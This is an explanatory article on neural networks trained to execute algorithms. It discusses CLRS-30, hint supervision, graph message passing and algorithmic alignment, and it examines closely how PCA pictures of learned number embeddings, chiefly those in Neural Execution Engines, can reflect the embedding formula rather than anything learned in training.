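# What low-dimensional projections show inside neural networks trained to execute algorithms

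## What are these networks, and how can their internal states be drawn?

A classical algorithm is a fixed list of instructions for solving a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers or finding the shortest route across a road map. A neural network is a long formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. Researchers can generate unlimited examples by running an algorithm on random inputs and recording what it does. They then train a network to reproduce the record. This task is called algorithm execution, and the field that studies it is usually called neural algorithmic reasoning.

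Ordinary algorithms can already do tasks such as sorting a list. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient by a researcher in the field, grants that an algorithm will always perform at least as well as a network imitating it, and quotes a referee who was "just not sure that this research should even exist". The networks are still worth studying because they behave so differently from algorithms on new inputs. An algorithm is correct at every input size, whereas a network trained on small inputs usually loses accuracy as the inputs grow. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) starts from this contrast. The correct procedure is also known step by step, so researchers can compare the network's internal states with it.

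Much of the recent work uses the same benchmark, CLRS-30. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, using thirty algorithms from a standard textbook. Each training input has 16 items, and each test input has 64. The paper's best network averaged about 51% on the test inputs, and by November 2026 Mohsenvand had reached 97 to 98%.

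### Training with and without hints

Take the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. Insertion sort works from left to right and slots each number into place among those it has already sorted, so the list passes through these states:

5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

A network trained without hints receives only the first and last of these as its example. A network trained with hints must also predict the states in between, one per step. (In CLRS-30 the numbers themselves stay put, and the network predicts for each number a pointer to the one that comes before it.) The quantity that training reduces is then a sum, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, write as

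$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_t L_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

where the first term measures the error in the final answer and the others measure the error in the predicted hints at each step $t$. During training the true hints can replace the network's own predictions as the input to the next step; the CLRS-30 recipe makes that replacement half the time. At test time the network runs on its own predictions alone, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

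The argument for hints is that correct outputs don't show which algorithm a network has learned. Every correct sorting algorithm turns the same list into the same sorted list, so only the intermediate states distinguish insertion sort from quicksort. Early results supported using hints. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks to find shortest paths on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of 100. The best network chose the right final link in the path for 89% of nodes with step-by-step supervision and 79% without it.

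Later results are less favorable to hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) found that dropping them improved its network's results on most CLRS-30 tasks, and that the version without hints also did better on inputs of up to 256 items. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that the benchmark's standard network mostly fails to predict the hints for insertion sort. They took the network's internal vectors partway through a run and passed them to the part that normally produces the final answer. By the fourth step, 32 of 64 lists already came out sorted, although insertion sort needs 14 or 15 steps on lists of that length. Their loss curves cover 1,000 training updates, against 10,000 in the benchmark's recipe, so longer training might have improved the hint predictions. Still, a network with hints in its training loss can evidently reach the right answer without following the textbook algorithm,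 so a picture of its internal states may not show that algorithm.

### Operations, steps or the whole algorithm

Researchers also differ in how much of the algorithm they train the network to perform. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) distinguishes three levels. At the finest level, the network learns a single operation, such as adding two numbers or picking the smallest of several, and a fixed outer program strings the operations together, as in *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020). At the middle level, one pass through the network corresponds to one step of the algorithm, as in the 2019 shortest-path work. At the coarsest level, the network is trained only on questions and final answers and has to learn how to get from one to the other.

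The grain at which a network learns an algorithm determines what the vectors inside it represent. A vector is a list of numbers, perhaps 16 or 128 of them, and can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the latent space. When the network learns single operations, the vectors of interest are the embeddings, which are learned vectors that represent inputs, such as the number 7, before any computation has started. When it learns steps, they are the hidden states, which the network holds for each item or graph node partway through a run. A network trained end to end also has hidden states, but its training doesn't specify what they should represent at any given point in the run.

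### Attention and message passing

Two designs account for nearly all the networks in this literature. One is the transformer, whose central operation is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation, but it works on any list of items. Each item starts as an embedding. From its current vector the network computes three more, by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update item $i$, the network takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every item $j$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Those scores become weights, and the new information for item $i$ is the weighted average of all the values. For all items at once,

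$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A transformer that has to find the smallest number in a list can do so if training shapes the queries and keys so that the smallest number gets by far the highest score. In practice several such operations, or heads, run side by side with different matrices.

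The other design is the graph neural network. Its input is a graph: a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, like towns and roads. A list counts as a graph too, with one node per element. Each node $v$ has a hidden state $h_v$, and one round of message passing updates all of them:

$$h_v \leftarrow U\Big(h_v,\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

For each neighbour $u$ of $v$, a small network $M$ computes a message from the states of both nodes and any data $e_{uv}$ on the edge between them, such as a road's length. The operator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages in a way that ignores their order, such as a sum, average, maximum or minimum. A second small network $U$ then computes the new state of $v$ from the combined message and the old state. Attention has the same form, with a weighted average in place of $\bigoplus$ and every item a neighbour of every other.

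The core, called the processor, sits between an encoder, which turns the raw input into vectors, and a decoder, which turns hidden states back into answers or hints. The network applies the same processor, with the same weights, at every step, so it can run for more steps when a larger graph needs them, whereas an ordinary stack of ten different layers is limited to ten layers of computation. The 2019 network learned to predict when to stop, while CLRS-30 takes the number of steps from the recorded run.

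### Why Bellman-Ford suits a graph network

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. It sets the start's distance to 0 and all the others to infinity, then updates every node in rounds until nothing changes. Suppose a road of length 5 joins the start S to town A, one of length 2 joins S to B, and one of length 1 joins B to A. After the first round, A has distance 5 and B has distance 2. In the second round, the algorithm compares A's distance of 5 with the 2 + 1 of going through B, and lowers it to 3. The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. After $k$ rounds, it has found every shortest path of at most $k$ roads.

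Here is the update next to a slightly trimmed version of the message-passing formula:

$$d(v) \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \big( d(u) + w(u,v) \big)$$

$$h_v \leftarrow U\Big(h_v,\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_u,\ w(u,v)\big)\Big)$$

In the first line, $w(u,v)$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and each node counts as its own neighbour at length 0 so that it can keep a distance it has already found. The two lines have the same structure. If the hidden state stores the current distance, $M$ only has to learn to add two numbers, the minimum takes the place of $\bigoplus$, and $U$ passes the result along. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with this minimum built in. A network that takes maxima can compute the same minimum by negating every message before taking the maximum and negating the result afterwards.

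The general name for such a fit is algorithmic alignment, and the definition comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*. Split the network into $n$ modules, and suppose that the network would carry out the algorithm if module $i$ computed the function $f_i$. Let $C(f_i)$ be the number of training examples that the module needs to learn $f_i$ to a chosen accuracy. The network aligns with the algorithm at level $M$ if

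$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i) \leq M$$

where $M$ is now a number of examples, and small is good. A graph network that imitates Bellman-Ford needs modules that learn an addition. A plain network that takes in the whole graph at once would have to learn the entire loop, which takes far more data. Bellman-Ford is one case of dynamic programming, the technique of building a solution out of the solutions to smaller subproblems. A great many textbook algorithms work that way, and *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) gives this as the reason why graph networks became the field's main tool.

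Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment lowers the number of examples needed, but under simplifying assumptions, including that the modules train one after another with correct labels for each. Their theorem also covers only test inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, so it doesn't apply to larger graphs, for which the evidence is mostly experimental. In the 2019 comparison, Veličković and colleagues changed only the operation $\bigoplus$ and measured how often the network picked the right final link on a shortest path.

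| Messages combined by | 20 nodes (training size) | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| average | 93% | 58% | 44% |
| sum | 80% | 52% | 37% |

The average performs nearly as well as the maximum on inputs of the training size, but it gets fewer than half of the links right on inputs five times as large.

### From vectors to a picture

Researchers cannot plot 128-dimensional vectors directly, so they first project them onto two or three dimensions. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.

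Write the vectors as $x_1, \dots, x_m$, after subtracting their mean so that the cloud of points centres on zero. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, meaning each coordinate's average squared distance from its mean. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two coordinates tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $u$ that the matrix only scales, so $Cu = \lambda u$. The scaling factor $\lambda$ is called the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the points along $u$. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second is the one with the next largest, and so on. The explained variance of the first $k$ components is their share of the total variance, $(\lambda_1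 + \dots + \lambda_k)$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

A case small enough to do by hand: suppose a network has embedded the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in two dimensions, at (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The mean is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each coordinate has variance (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the covariance is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. So

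$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5). The two diagonals are therefore the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5, and the first component explains 4.5/5, or 90%, of the variance. The four numbers have projections of −2.12, −2.12, 2.12 and 2.12 onto this component.

That one-dimensional picture keeps 90% of the variance and clearly separates small numbers from large ones, but it puts 1 exactly on top of 2, and 3 on top of 4. All the information that distinguishes the numbers in each pair is in the 10% of the variance that the projection discards, and a network would need that information to sort correctly. Explained variance measures how much of the spread a picture preserves, but PCA can't show whether the network's answers depend on that spread, because it doesn't use the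 answers in its calculation.

Whether a share of variance is high depends on the number of dimensions. If 128-dimensional vectors spread evenly in every direction, any three directions would hold 3/128 of the variance, or 2.3%, the baseline that Mirjanić and colleagues use. With a limited number of points, the top three would hold somewhat more by chance. Large shares are also common in data unrelated to algorithms. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on DNA from microbial communities, notes that two components capturing over 95% of the variance is not unusual in practice.

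PCA plots of these networks show either embeddings or hidden states. A plot of embeddings has one point per number. The embedding of 7 is the same in every list, so the plot shows how the network represents its inputs but not what it does with them afterwards. A plot of hidden states follows the computation. The same node can have a different hidden state at each step and on each graph, so the researcher has to choose how to turn these states into points.

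Recording 100 runs of 10 steps each on graphs of 16 nodes, with a hidden state of 128 numbers per node, would produce 16,000 vectors. In their study of shortest-path networks, Mirjanić and colleagues first reduce each graph to one vector per step by taking the largest value of each coordinate across all nodes. They then draw two kinds of plot. The first has one point for each step of each run, which in this example gives 1,000 points in 128 dimensions, and a line through a run's ten points traces its path. The second has one point per run, made by joining the run's ten vectors end to end. This gives 100 points in 1,280 dimensions, and nearby points represent runs that were similar from beginning to end.

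The explained variance of the two plots is not comparable. When each step is a point, the variance includes movement that every run shares, such as a common drift from the first step to the last. When each run is a point, subtracting the mean removes this shared movement. A high explained variance in the first kind of plot may therefore reflect change over time more than differences between graphs.

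### Four ways for an input to be new

Saying that a network "generalises" can mean at least four things. Suppose a network is trained to sort lists of up to eight whole numbers between 0 and 99, and no training list contains 37 or contains both 12 and 58.

| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen combination | 58, 12, 90 | 12 and 58 are both familiar, but never occurred together |
| Held-out value | 37, 12, 90 | 37 lies inside the training range and never occurred |
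| Out-of-range value | 140, 12, 90 | 140 is larger than anything in training |
| Larger input | 64 familiar numbers | the list is eight times the longest in training |

A network that passes one of these tests may still fail the next. Suppose it keeps its embeddings in a table with one row per number. It could learn the order of the familiar numbers perfectly and sort 58, 12, 90 correctly, while the row for 37, which never appeared in training, still held its initial random values. The table would have no row for 140. A network that computes its embeddings from a number's size or digits would produce a vector for 140, but no training example required that vector to be sensible. Size generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on longer lists or larger graphs, is a separate test. Even when every number in the list is familiar, the network can fail because it has to run longer or choose among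 more candidates.

CLRS-30 tests the last of these. Its numerical inputs lie between 0 and 1 in both training and testing, and only the number of items grows, fourfold. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that CLRS-30's successor, SALSA-CLRS, goes up to a hundredfold.

In practice the tests are hard to separate. A list of 64 numbers is bound to contain new combinations, and a larger graph can push quantities inside the network out of range even when every input value is familiar. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) observed this in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*. They trained 23 networks, each from different random starting weights, on breadth-first search, which marks the nodes reachable from a start one ring of neighbours at a time. The training set was 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes. On large test graphs that were both deep and densely connected, 6 of the 23 networks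 marked nodes as reached before the search could have got there. All six had reproduced every hint on every training graph.

The failures came from one input, the number of neighbours of each node, which was higher in the dense graphs than it usually had been in training. Holding that input at a typical value fixed all six networks without changing their weights. Depth alone was not the cause, since all 23 networks solved sparse mazes in which the search had to travel hundreds of steps. An experimenter who saw only the accuracy on large graphs would have recorded a failure of size generalisation, when the cause was an input value at the edge of the training range. Some of the SALSA-CLRS benchmark's own networks did fail with depth. They never receive the number of neighbours as an input, and they began to fail at a fixed step on both sparse and dense graphs.

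## How does a network trained to sort arrange the numbers?

The idea that networks trained to sort put numbers in order internally goes back to *Neural Execution Engines*, the 2020 paper in which Yan and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the smallest number in a list. Their plots of the vectors the network learned for the numbers looked very regular. Some of that regularity comes from training, but some is fixed in advance by the way the network receives its numbers.

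### Finding one minimum at a time

Selection sort scans a list for the smallest number, moves that number to the end of a second list, and repeats this on the numbers that are left. In the version that Yan and colleagues built, the network does only the scanning, and an ordinary program calls it in a loop.

The sort requires a record of which numbers have already been used. A plain transformer trained on this task receives the unsorted list and the sorted list so far, and has to infer which numbers remain. Yan and colleagues instead gave their network a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per list position. A 1 removes the number at that position from the attention calculation, so that it gets no weight, and a 0 leaves it in.

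At each call the network outputs the smallest visible number, written in binary, and a pointer to that number's position. The pointer marks the position that gets the most weight in the network's last attention layer. A second, much smaller network then computes the next mask from the old mask and the pointer. This second network is convolutional, which means it applies the same calculation at every position, using only that position and its immediate neighbours, so it can handle a list of any length. Yan and colleagues also tried a transformer with a label for each position, but it often failed on positions that did not appear in training.

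Take the list 9, 4, 12, followed by an end marker. The sort runs like this:

| Call | Mask before | Number produced | Pointer | Mask after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 9 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 12 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 0 | end marker | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

During training, the network learns to treat the end marker as infinity, larger than every number, so it outputs the marker last, and the marker shows where the list ends.

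For selection sort, updating the mask only requires adding a 1 at the pointer's position. In merge sort, which combines two sorted lists into one, the mask leaves one number from each list visible. The network picks the smaller one, and the new mask hides it and uncovers the next number in the same list. These changes happen close to the pointer, so a network that uses only neighbouring positions can make them.

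### Numbers as sums of bit vectors

In binary, 9 is 1001: one eight, no fours, no twos and one 1. Yan and colleagues' network has one learned vector for each binary digit, or bit, and embeds a number by adding up the vectors of the bits that are 1. For 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255,

$$\text{emb}(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{7} x_i v_i$$

where $x_i$ is the bit worth $2^i$ and $v_i$ is the vector for that bit. So 9 becomes $v_0 + v_3$, 4 becomes $v_2$, and 12 becomes $v_2 + v_3$. Zero becomes the zero vector. Infinity isn't a sum of bits and has a learned vector of its own.

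The sorting network has a 16-entry vector for each of the eight input bits, for a total of 128 adjustable values. The usual alternative, one-hot input, gives each number its own vector. With vectors of the same size, 256 numbers would require 4,096 values.

With so few adjustable values, the embeddings can't move independently. Going from an even number to the next odd number always adds $v_0$, whether the step is from 4 to 5 or from 200 to 201. But the formula alone doesn't put the numbers in order. The number 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so their embeddings share no bit vector, and they will be neighbours only if training makes $v_7$ close to the sum of the other seven. For the numbers to sit in order at equal distances on a straight line, each bit vector must be twice the one before, so that $v_i = 2^i u$ for some vector $u$ and $\text{emb}(x) = x u$.

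Even without such a line, the size of a number is easy to recover from its embedding. Suppose the eight bit vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Eight random vectors with 16 entries almost certainly are. Then there is a direction $w$ for which

$$w \cdot v_0 = 1, \quad w \cdot v_1 = 2, \quad w \cdot v_2 = 4, \quad \dots, \quad w \cdot v_7 = 128$$

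because these are eight independent equations in 16 unknowns. Taking the dot product of $w$ with any embedding gives

$$w \cdot \text{emb}(x) = \sum_i x_i 2^i = x$$

The embeddings therefore contain a perfect magnitude direction before training, so finding one after training is no evidence that learning to sort created it. PCA, by contrast, shows whether the directions along which the embeddings vary most are related to magnitude, and training could well affect that.

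### Accuracy on short and long lists

Yan and colleagues trained their networks on lists of up to eight whole numbers between 0 and 255. For the plain transformer, 95% of the training lists were random and 5% contained numbers close to one another in value. The test lists were harder, with 40% of them made up of close numbers. A list counted as correct only if every number came out in the right place.

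The plain transformer learned to sort lists of eight numbers, but its accuracy was under 10% on lists of 100. The network with the mask, which hides numbers already used, scored 100% on lists of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Yan and colleagues attribute the plain transformer's failure to its attention becoming less sharp as lists grow, which the mask prevents.

This comparison has a weakness. According to the summary of the reviews of Yan and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, the conference that published it, the main experiments contain no direct comparison with a plain transformer, and the two sorting set-ups seem to differ slightly. A reviewer also asked whether the improvement came from the mask or from the extra supervision, since the new network apparently sees the correct mask at every training step. After the authors replied, the same reviewer credited the learned mask. Small differences in set-up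 are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the gap reflects the combined effect of the mask and its supervision.

The minimum-finder trained on sorting also works on other tasks. Combined with a second network trained to add, it ran Dijkstra's algorithm, another method for finding shortest paths, with almost no errors on graphs of up to 100 nodes. It did equally well at finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect every node. When Yan and colleagues instead trained the network on the steps of the spanning-tree algorithm and tested it on several types of graph, it found a correct tree for only 92% of 100-node graphs. They attribute the lower accuracy to a shift in the data distribution between training and test, which suggests that what the minimum-finder learns depends on the numbers it is trained on.

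### Why close numbers are hard

Most of the errors in these experiments involve numbers that differ by small amounts. Yan and colleagues list some outputs of the plain transformer with one-hot input. Given the numbers from 125 to 132 in scrambled order, it left out 131 and got the rest right. Given those from 237 to 244, it produced 237, 238, 240, 244, 243, an end marker, 237 again and 242. It also made mistakes on random lists, though fewer. In one, it replaced 241 with 53, which was not in the list.

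A small calculation suggests why close values are hard to separate. Suppose a network finds the minimum by attention, and the score of a number $x$ is $-0.05x$. The softmax then gives 1 about 21,000 times as much weight as 200, but it gives 53 only 1.05 times as much weight as 54. If 53 and 54 are the only numbers left, their weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so the output is a nearly even mixture of the two. To give 53 a weight of 0.99, the network would need scores that fall by 4.6 per unit, or about 1,170 over the range from 0 to 255. A real transformer with six layers has other ways to separate close numbers, but they all have to amplify a small difference without losing the large ones.

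The form of the input affects how well the network does this. Yan and colleagues compared three forms on lists of eight numbers, using the original transformer and a modified one with stronger connections between layers and a different formula for attention scores.

| Form of input | Original transformer | Modified transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bit vectors, added up | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| One-hot, a separate vector per number | 93.1% | 89.6% |
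| Raw bits, no learned vectors | 77.1% | 84.8% |

Summed bit vectors do best in both columns. One plausible reason is that different numbers share the same vectors. In a one-hot table, training directly adjusts the vector for 131 only when 131 appears in a list, whereas it adjusts $v_0$ whenever any odd number appears, which happens in nearly every list. The poor result for raw bits shows that binary notation isn't enough without learned vectors. Accuracy still fell steeply on longer lists in every version.

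### What the PCA pictures contain

To make the pictures, Yan and colleagues projected the embeddings of the numbers onto their first three principal components for networks trained on sorting, addition and multiplication. The addition and multiplication networks were accurate too. Both reached 100%, and the addition network did so on unseen combinations.

In the sorting picture, the numbers form many small clusters, and arrows trace a Z-shaped path along which the numbers increase by one. In the addition and multiplication pictures, the numbers form several lines and follow a regular pattern along them. One of the addition pictures comes from a network that was not trained on 65% of the numbers, yet those numbers still appear in their logical places. In all the pictures, infinity lies apart from the other points. The three components account for about 75% of the variance, but this figure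 means little without a baseline for embeddings built from bits.

It is tempting to see the Z as a number line that training has folded up. However, the bit formula produces a Z with no training at all. Choose three bit vectors in two dimensions by hand:

$$v_0 = (2, 0), \qquad v_1 = (0, -2), \qquad v_2 = (10, 0)$$

The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 then sit at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, −2), a small cluster that forms a Z when the points are joined in order. The numbers 4 to 7 form an identical cluster ten units to the right, because each sits at the position of the number four below it, plus $v_2$.

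This happens for almost any choice of vectors. Four consecutive numbers starting at a multiple of four always form a parallelogram with sides $v_0$ and $v_1$, and the path through them in numerical order follows one side, a diagonal and then the opposite side. PCA projects parallelograms onto parallelograms, so the shape remains visible unless the projection flattens it. Training determines the length and direction of each bit vector. If a few of the vectors are much longer than the rest, numbers that have the same values for those bits form clusters.

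The lines in the arithmetic pictures are better evidence of learning. The formula places the numbers at the corners of a stretched cube in up to eight dimensions, and no three corners of a cube lie on a straight line. Three or more numbers can line up exactly only if the bit vectors are related in some special way, at least in the projection, such as two of them being parallel. Learning such a relation could help the network add. If each bit vector were exactly double the one before, adding the embeddings of two numbers would give the embedding of their sum. All the numbers would then lie on a single line. The pictures show several separate lines, but this is still closer to a single line than random vectors would usually come.

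### Order and dependence on the task

In Yan and colleagues' PCA figure, the best evidence of whether training has put the numbers in order comes from steps where many bits change at once, such as 63 to 64 or 127 to 128. If the path stays smooth there, the network has learned to balance one long vector against several shorter ones, which the formula doesn't guarantee. One of the paper's reviewers called the figure "very nice visually" but uninformative, because close numbers would be expected to lie close together anyway. That is fair for many pairs, such as 4 and 5, which differ in one bit and are therefore near each other whenever $v_0$ is short. It isn't true of 127 and 128, which differ in all eight bits.

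The vector for infinity can be anywhere, whereas every other point has to be a sum of bit vectors. It would be surprising if infinity happened to land inside the pattern, so its position outside is only weak evidence that the network represents infinity as larger than 255.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the structure varies with the task. They are probably right, since the same formula gave clusters for sorting and lines for arithmetic. But the networks differed in other ways too. The vectors had 16 entries for sorting, 24 for addition and 28 for multiplication, and the multiplication network worked with 12-bit numbers, 250 of which appear in the picture. Networks trained on the same task from different starting weights may also arrange their numbers differently. A cleaner test would be to train several networks on each task, with the same range of numbers and vector size, and check whether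 the pictures for one task resemble one another more than they resemble those for another.

### Magnitude in language models

Language models are trained mainly to predict text and don't usually have a bit formula built in, but researchers have repeatedly found directions in them that track magnitude. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) used PCA to find a number line whose spacing shrinks as the numbers grow, and Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found close to logarithmic spacing in Llama and Mistral models. The task also matters. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that the numbers from 1 to 9 kept much the same relative arrangement across most tasks, but that each task placed them along largely different directions of the latent space. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes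 a unit in Llama-3.1-8B that responds most strongly to numbers near 18, so magnitude isn't always represented as a simple line. A model may also have a clear magnitude direction without using it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, could read numbers off the hidden states of Mistral-7B with a typical error of about 2.3% on synthetic text, but when asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, the model was right only half the time. Cacioli found that comparisons depended on magnitude in early layers, where the logarithmic spacing was weakest, and hardly at all in the later layers where it was clearest. The best evidence that a model does use such a direction comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and changed its hidden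 state along a single direction. When the prompt contained 12 and 61, and they replaced the value for 12 along that direction with the value for 99, the model answered 12. Such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 94% of tests with two-digit numbers. They found this direction by searching for one that would change the answer, a method they used wherever the principal components had too little effect.

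## Does the arrangement extend to numbers never seen in training?

Yan and colleagues tested unseen numbers only on addition. They removed a random selection of the 256 possible 8-bit numbers from a network's training data, trained it to add, and then measured its accuracy on additions involving those numbers.

| Numbers in training | Numbers withheld | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 100% |
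| 224 | 32 | 100% |
| 192 | 64 | 100% |
| 128 | 128 | 100% |
| 89 | 167 | 100% |
| 76 | 180 | 99.00% |
| 64 | 192 | 96.53% |

When training includes all 256 numbers, the test covers only unseen combinations of them. The other rows also test numbers withheld from training, and accuracy stayed at 100% until Yan and colleagues had removed about 70% of the numbers. The picture that shows unseen numbers in their logical positions comes from training with 65% of the numbers withheld, which matches the network trained on 89 numbers.

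Every number appears in the sorting network's 20,000 training lists, hundreds of times on average. In a later summary, Mirjanić and colleagues describe the chains of numbers in the sorting picture and the patterns in the pictures for other tasks, then write that "these patterns extend to values not seen during training". That is true of addition, but Yan and colleagues report no test of sorting with withheld numbers. The addition result doesn't show that the same holds for sorting, because the two tasks use the bits differently. The lowest bit of a sum depends only on the lowest bits of the two numbers, whereas a comparison depends on the highest bit at which they differ.

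### What the bit formula guarantees

The embedding formula published by Yan and colleagues leaves nothing to interpolate, although they describe their network as interpolating the numbers missing from training. This is a deduction from the formula, and they did not test it.

Five is 101 in binary, so its embedding is the sum of two bit vectors:

$$\text{emb}(5) = v_2 + v_0 = \text{emb}(4) + \text{emb}(1)$$

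This equation holds whether or not 5 occurred in training. The same goes for 37, which is 32 + 4 + 1:

$$\text{emb}(37) = \text{emb}(36) + \text{emb}(33) - \text{emb}(32)$$

In the projection, the positions of 32, 33 and 36 determine the position of 37, which lies at the fourth corner of a parallelogram. The positions of the eight powers of two from 1 to 128 determine the positions of all 256 numbers.

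Training adjusts all eight bit vectors many times even when some numbers are withheld, because each bit is 1 in about 32 of 64 randomly chosen numbers. The embedding of a withheld number is built entirely from these trained vectors. Even an untrained network would place the withheld numbers in their logical positions, because the two equations also hold for random bit vectors.

The formula also limits how the variance can spread. Each bit is 1 in half of the 256 numbers, so its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/4. Any two different bits have a covariance of zero, because all four combinations of their values are equally common. Subtracting the mean embedding from $\text{emb}(x)$ leaves $\sum_i (x_i - \tfrac12) v_i$, and the covariance matrix of the embeddings is therefore

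$$C = \sum_{i,j} \text{cov}(x_i, x_j)\, v_i v_j^{\top} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=0}^{7} v_i v_i^{\top}$$

A sum of eight such terms has at most eight non-zero eigenvalues. The addition network's embeddings have 24 entries, but at least 16 of the 24 principal components explain no variance at all, before training or after it. (Including infinity in the plot can add one more direction.)

This gives the baseline for the roughly 75% of the variance that Yan and colleagues' three components capture. The formula rules out an even spread over all 24 dimensions, which would put 3/24, or 12.5%, in three components. If the eight bit vectors were perpendicular and equally long, three components would hold 3/8, or 37.5%. Random vectors would give more, because some of them point in similar directions by chance. If their entries are independent and normally distributed, the share is roughly 60% with 24 entries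 per vector and 65% with the sorting network's 16, according to a standard approximation from random matrix theory.

So 75% is slightly above what random bit vectors would typically give, but well below what an orderly number system could produce. If the bit vectors were perpendicular and each were twice as long as the one before, three components would hold 98.4% of the variance. If they all pointed in the same direction instead, one component would hold all of it.

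### What training still has to supply

Training has to set the lengths and directions of the bit vectors and also adjust the later layers so that they turn two embeddings into a correct sum. The drop to 96.53% with 64 training numbers probably comes from the later layers, since the bit vectors still get plenty of training with that many numbers.

That drop could also come from having fewer pairs to train on. Sixty-four numbers form only 4,096 ordered pairs, compared with 65,536 for all 256, so the network trained on the fewest numbers also had the fewest different sums to learn from. Training on 4,096 pairs drawn from all 256 numbers would show whether the drop comes from having fewer numbers or fewer pairs.

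A much simpler task shows that later layers can fail on familiar parts. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained transformers to multiply two bits, each written as +1 or −1, but left one of the four combinations out of training. Ordinary transformers got every seen combination right and scored 0% on the missing one. Suppose the missing case is (−1, −1), for which the correct answer is +1. The formula $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ gives the right answer on the other three cases but gives −3 on this one. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that, among the functions that fit the training data, transformers tend to learn one of low degree, meaning one that multiplies few bits together. The formula above has degree 1, whereas the true rule $x_1 x_2$ has degree 2.

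Yan and colleagues' test avoids this problem. With 64 random numbers in training, each of the four combinations of any two bits occurs about 16 times. The network has therefore seen every pair of bits in a withheld number, and only the complete eight-bit pattern is new. This makes the test easier than "never seen" suggests, although the network still has to learn the rule. Ma and colleagues also trained transformers on three-digit addition using 0.4% of the possible pairs. The ordinary transformer got only 1% of the remaining sums right, even though all the digits had appeared in training. A version with an attention pattern that lined up matching digits got 60% right.

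In theory, very few examples can be enough. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) analyses an idealised two-layer network and finds that adding two 10-bit numbers requires 40 training examples, out of more than a million possible inputs. However, these examples follow templates designed around the bits, so unlike random sums, they already contain much of the algorithm's structure.

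### The missing control

The best comparison for Yan and colleagues' picture would be the same plot drawn with the bit vectors at their random starting values and the same withheld numbers marked. Any order that appears in both plots comes from the formula. They could then freeze those random vectors, train only the later layers, and check whether accuracy on withheld numbers falls.

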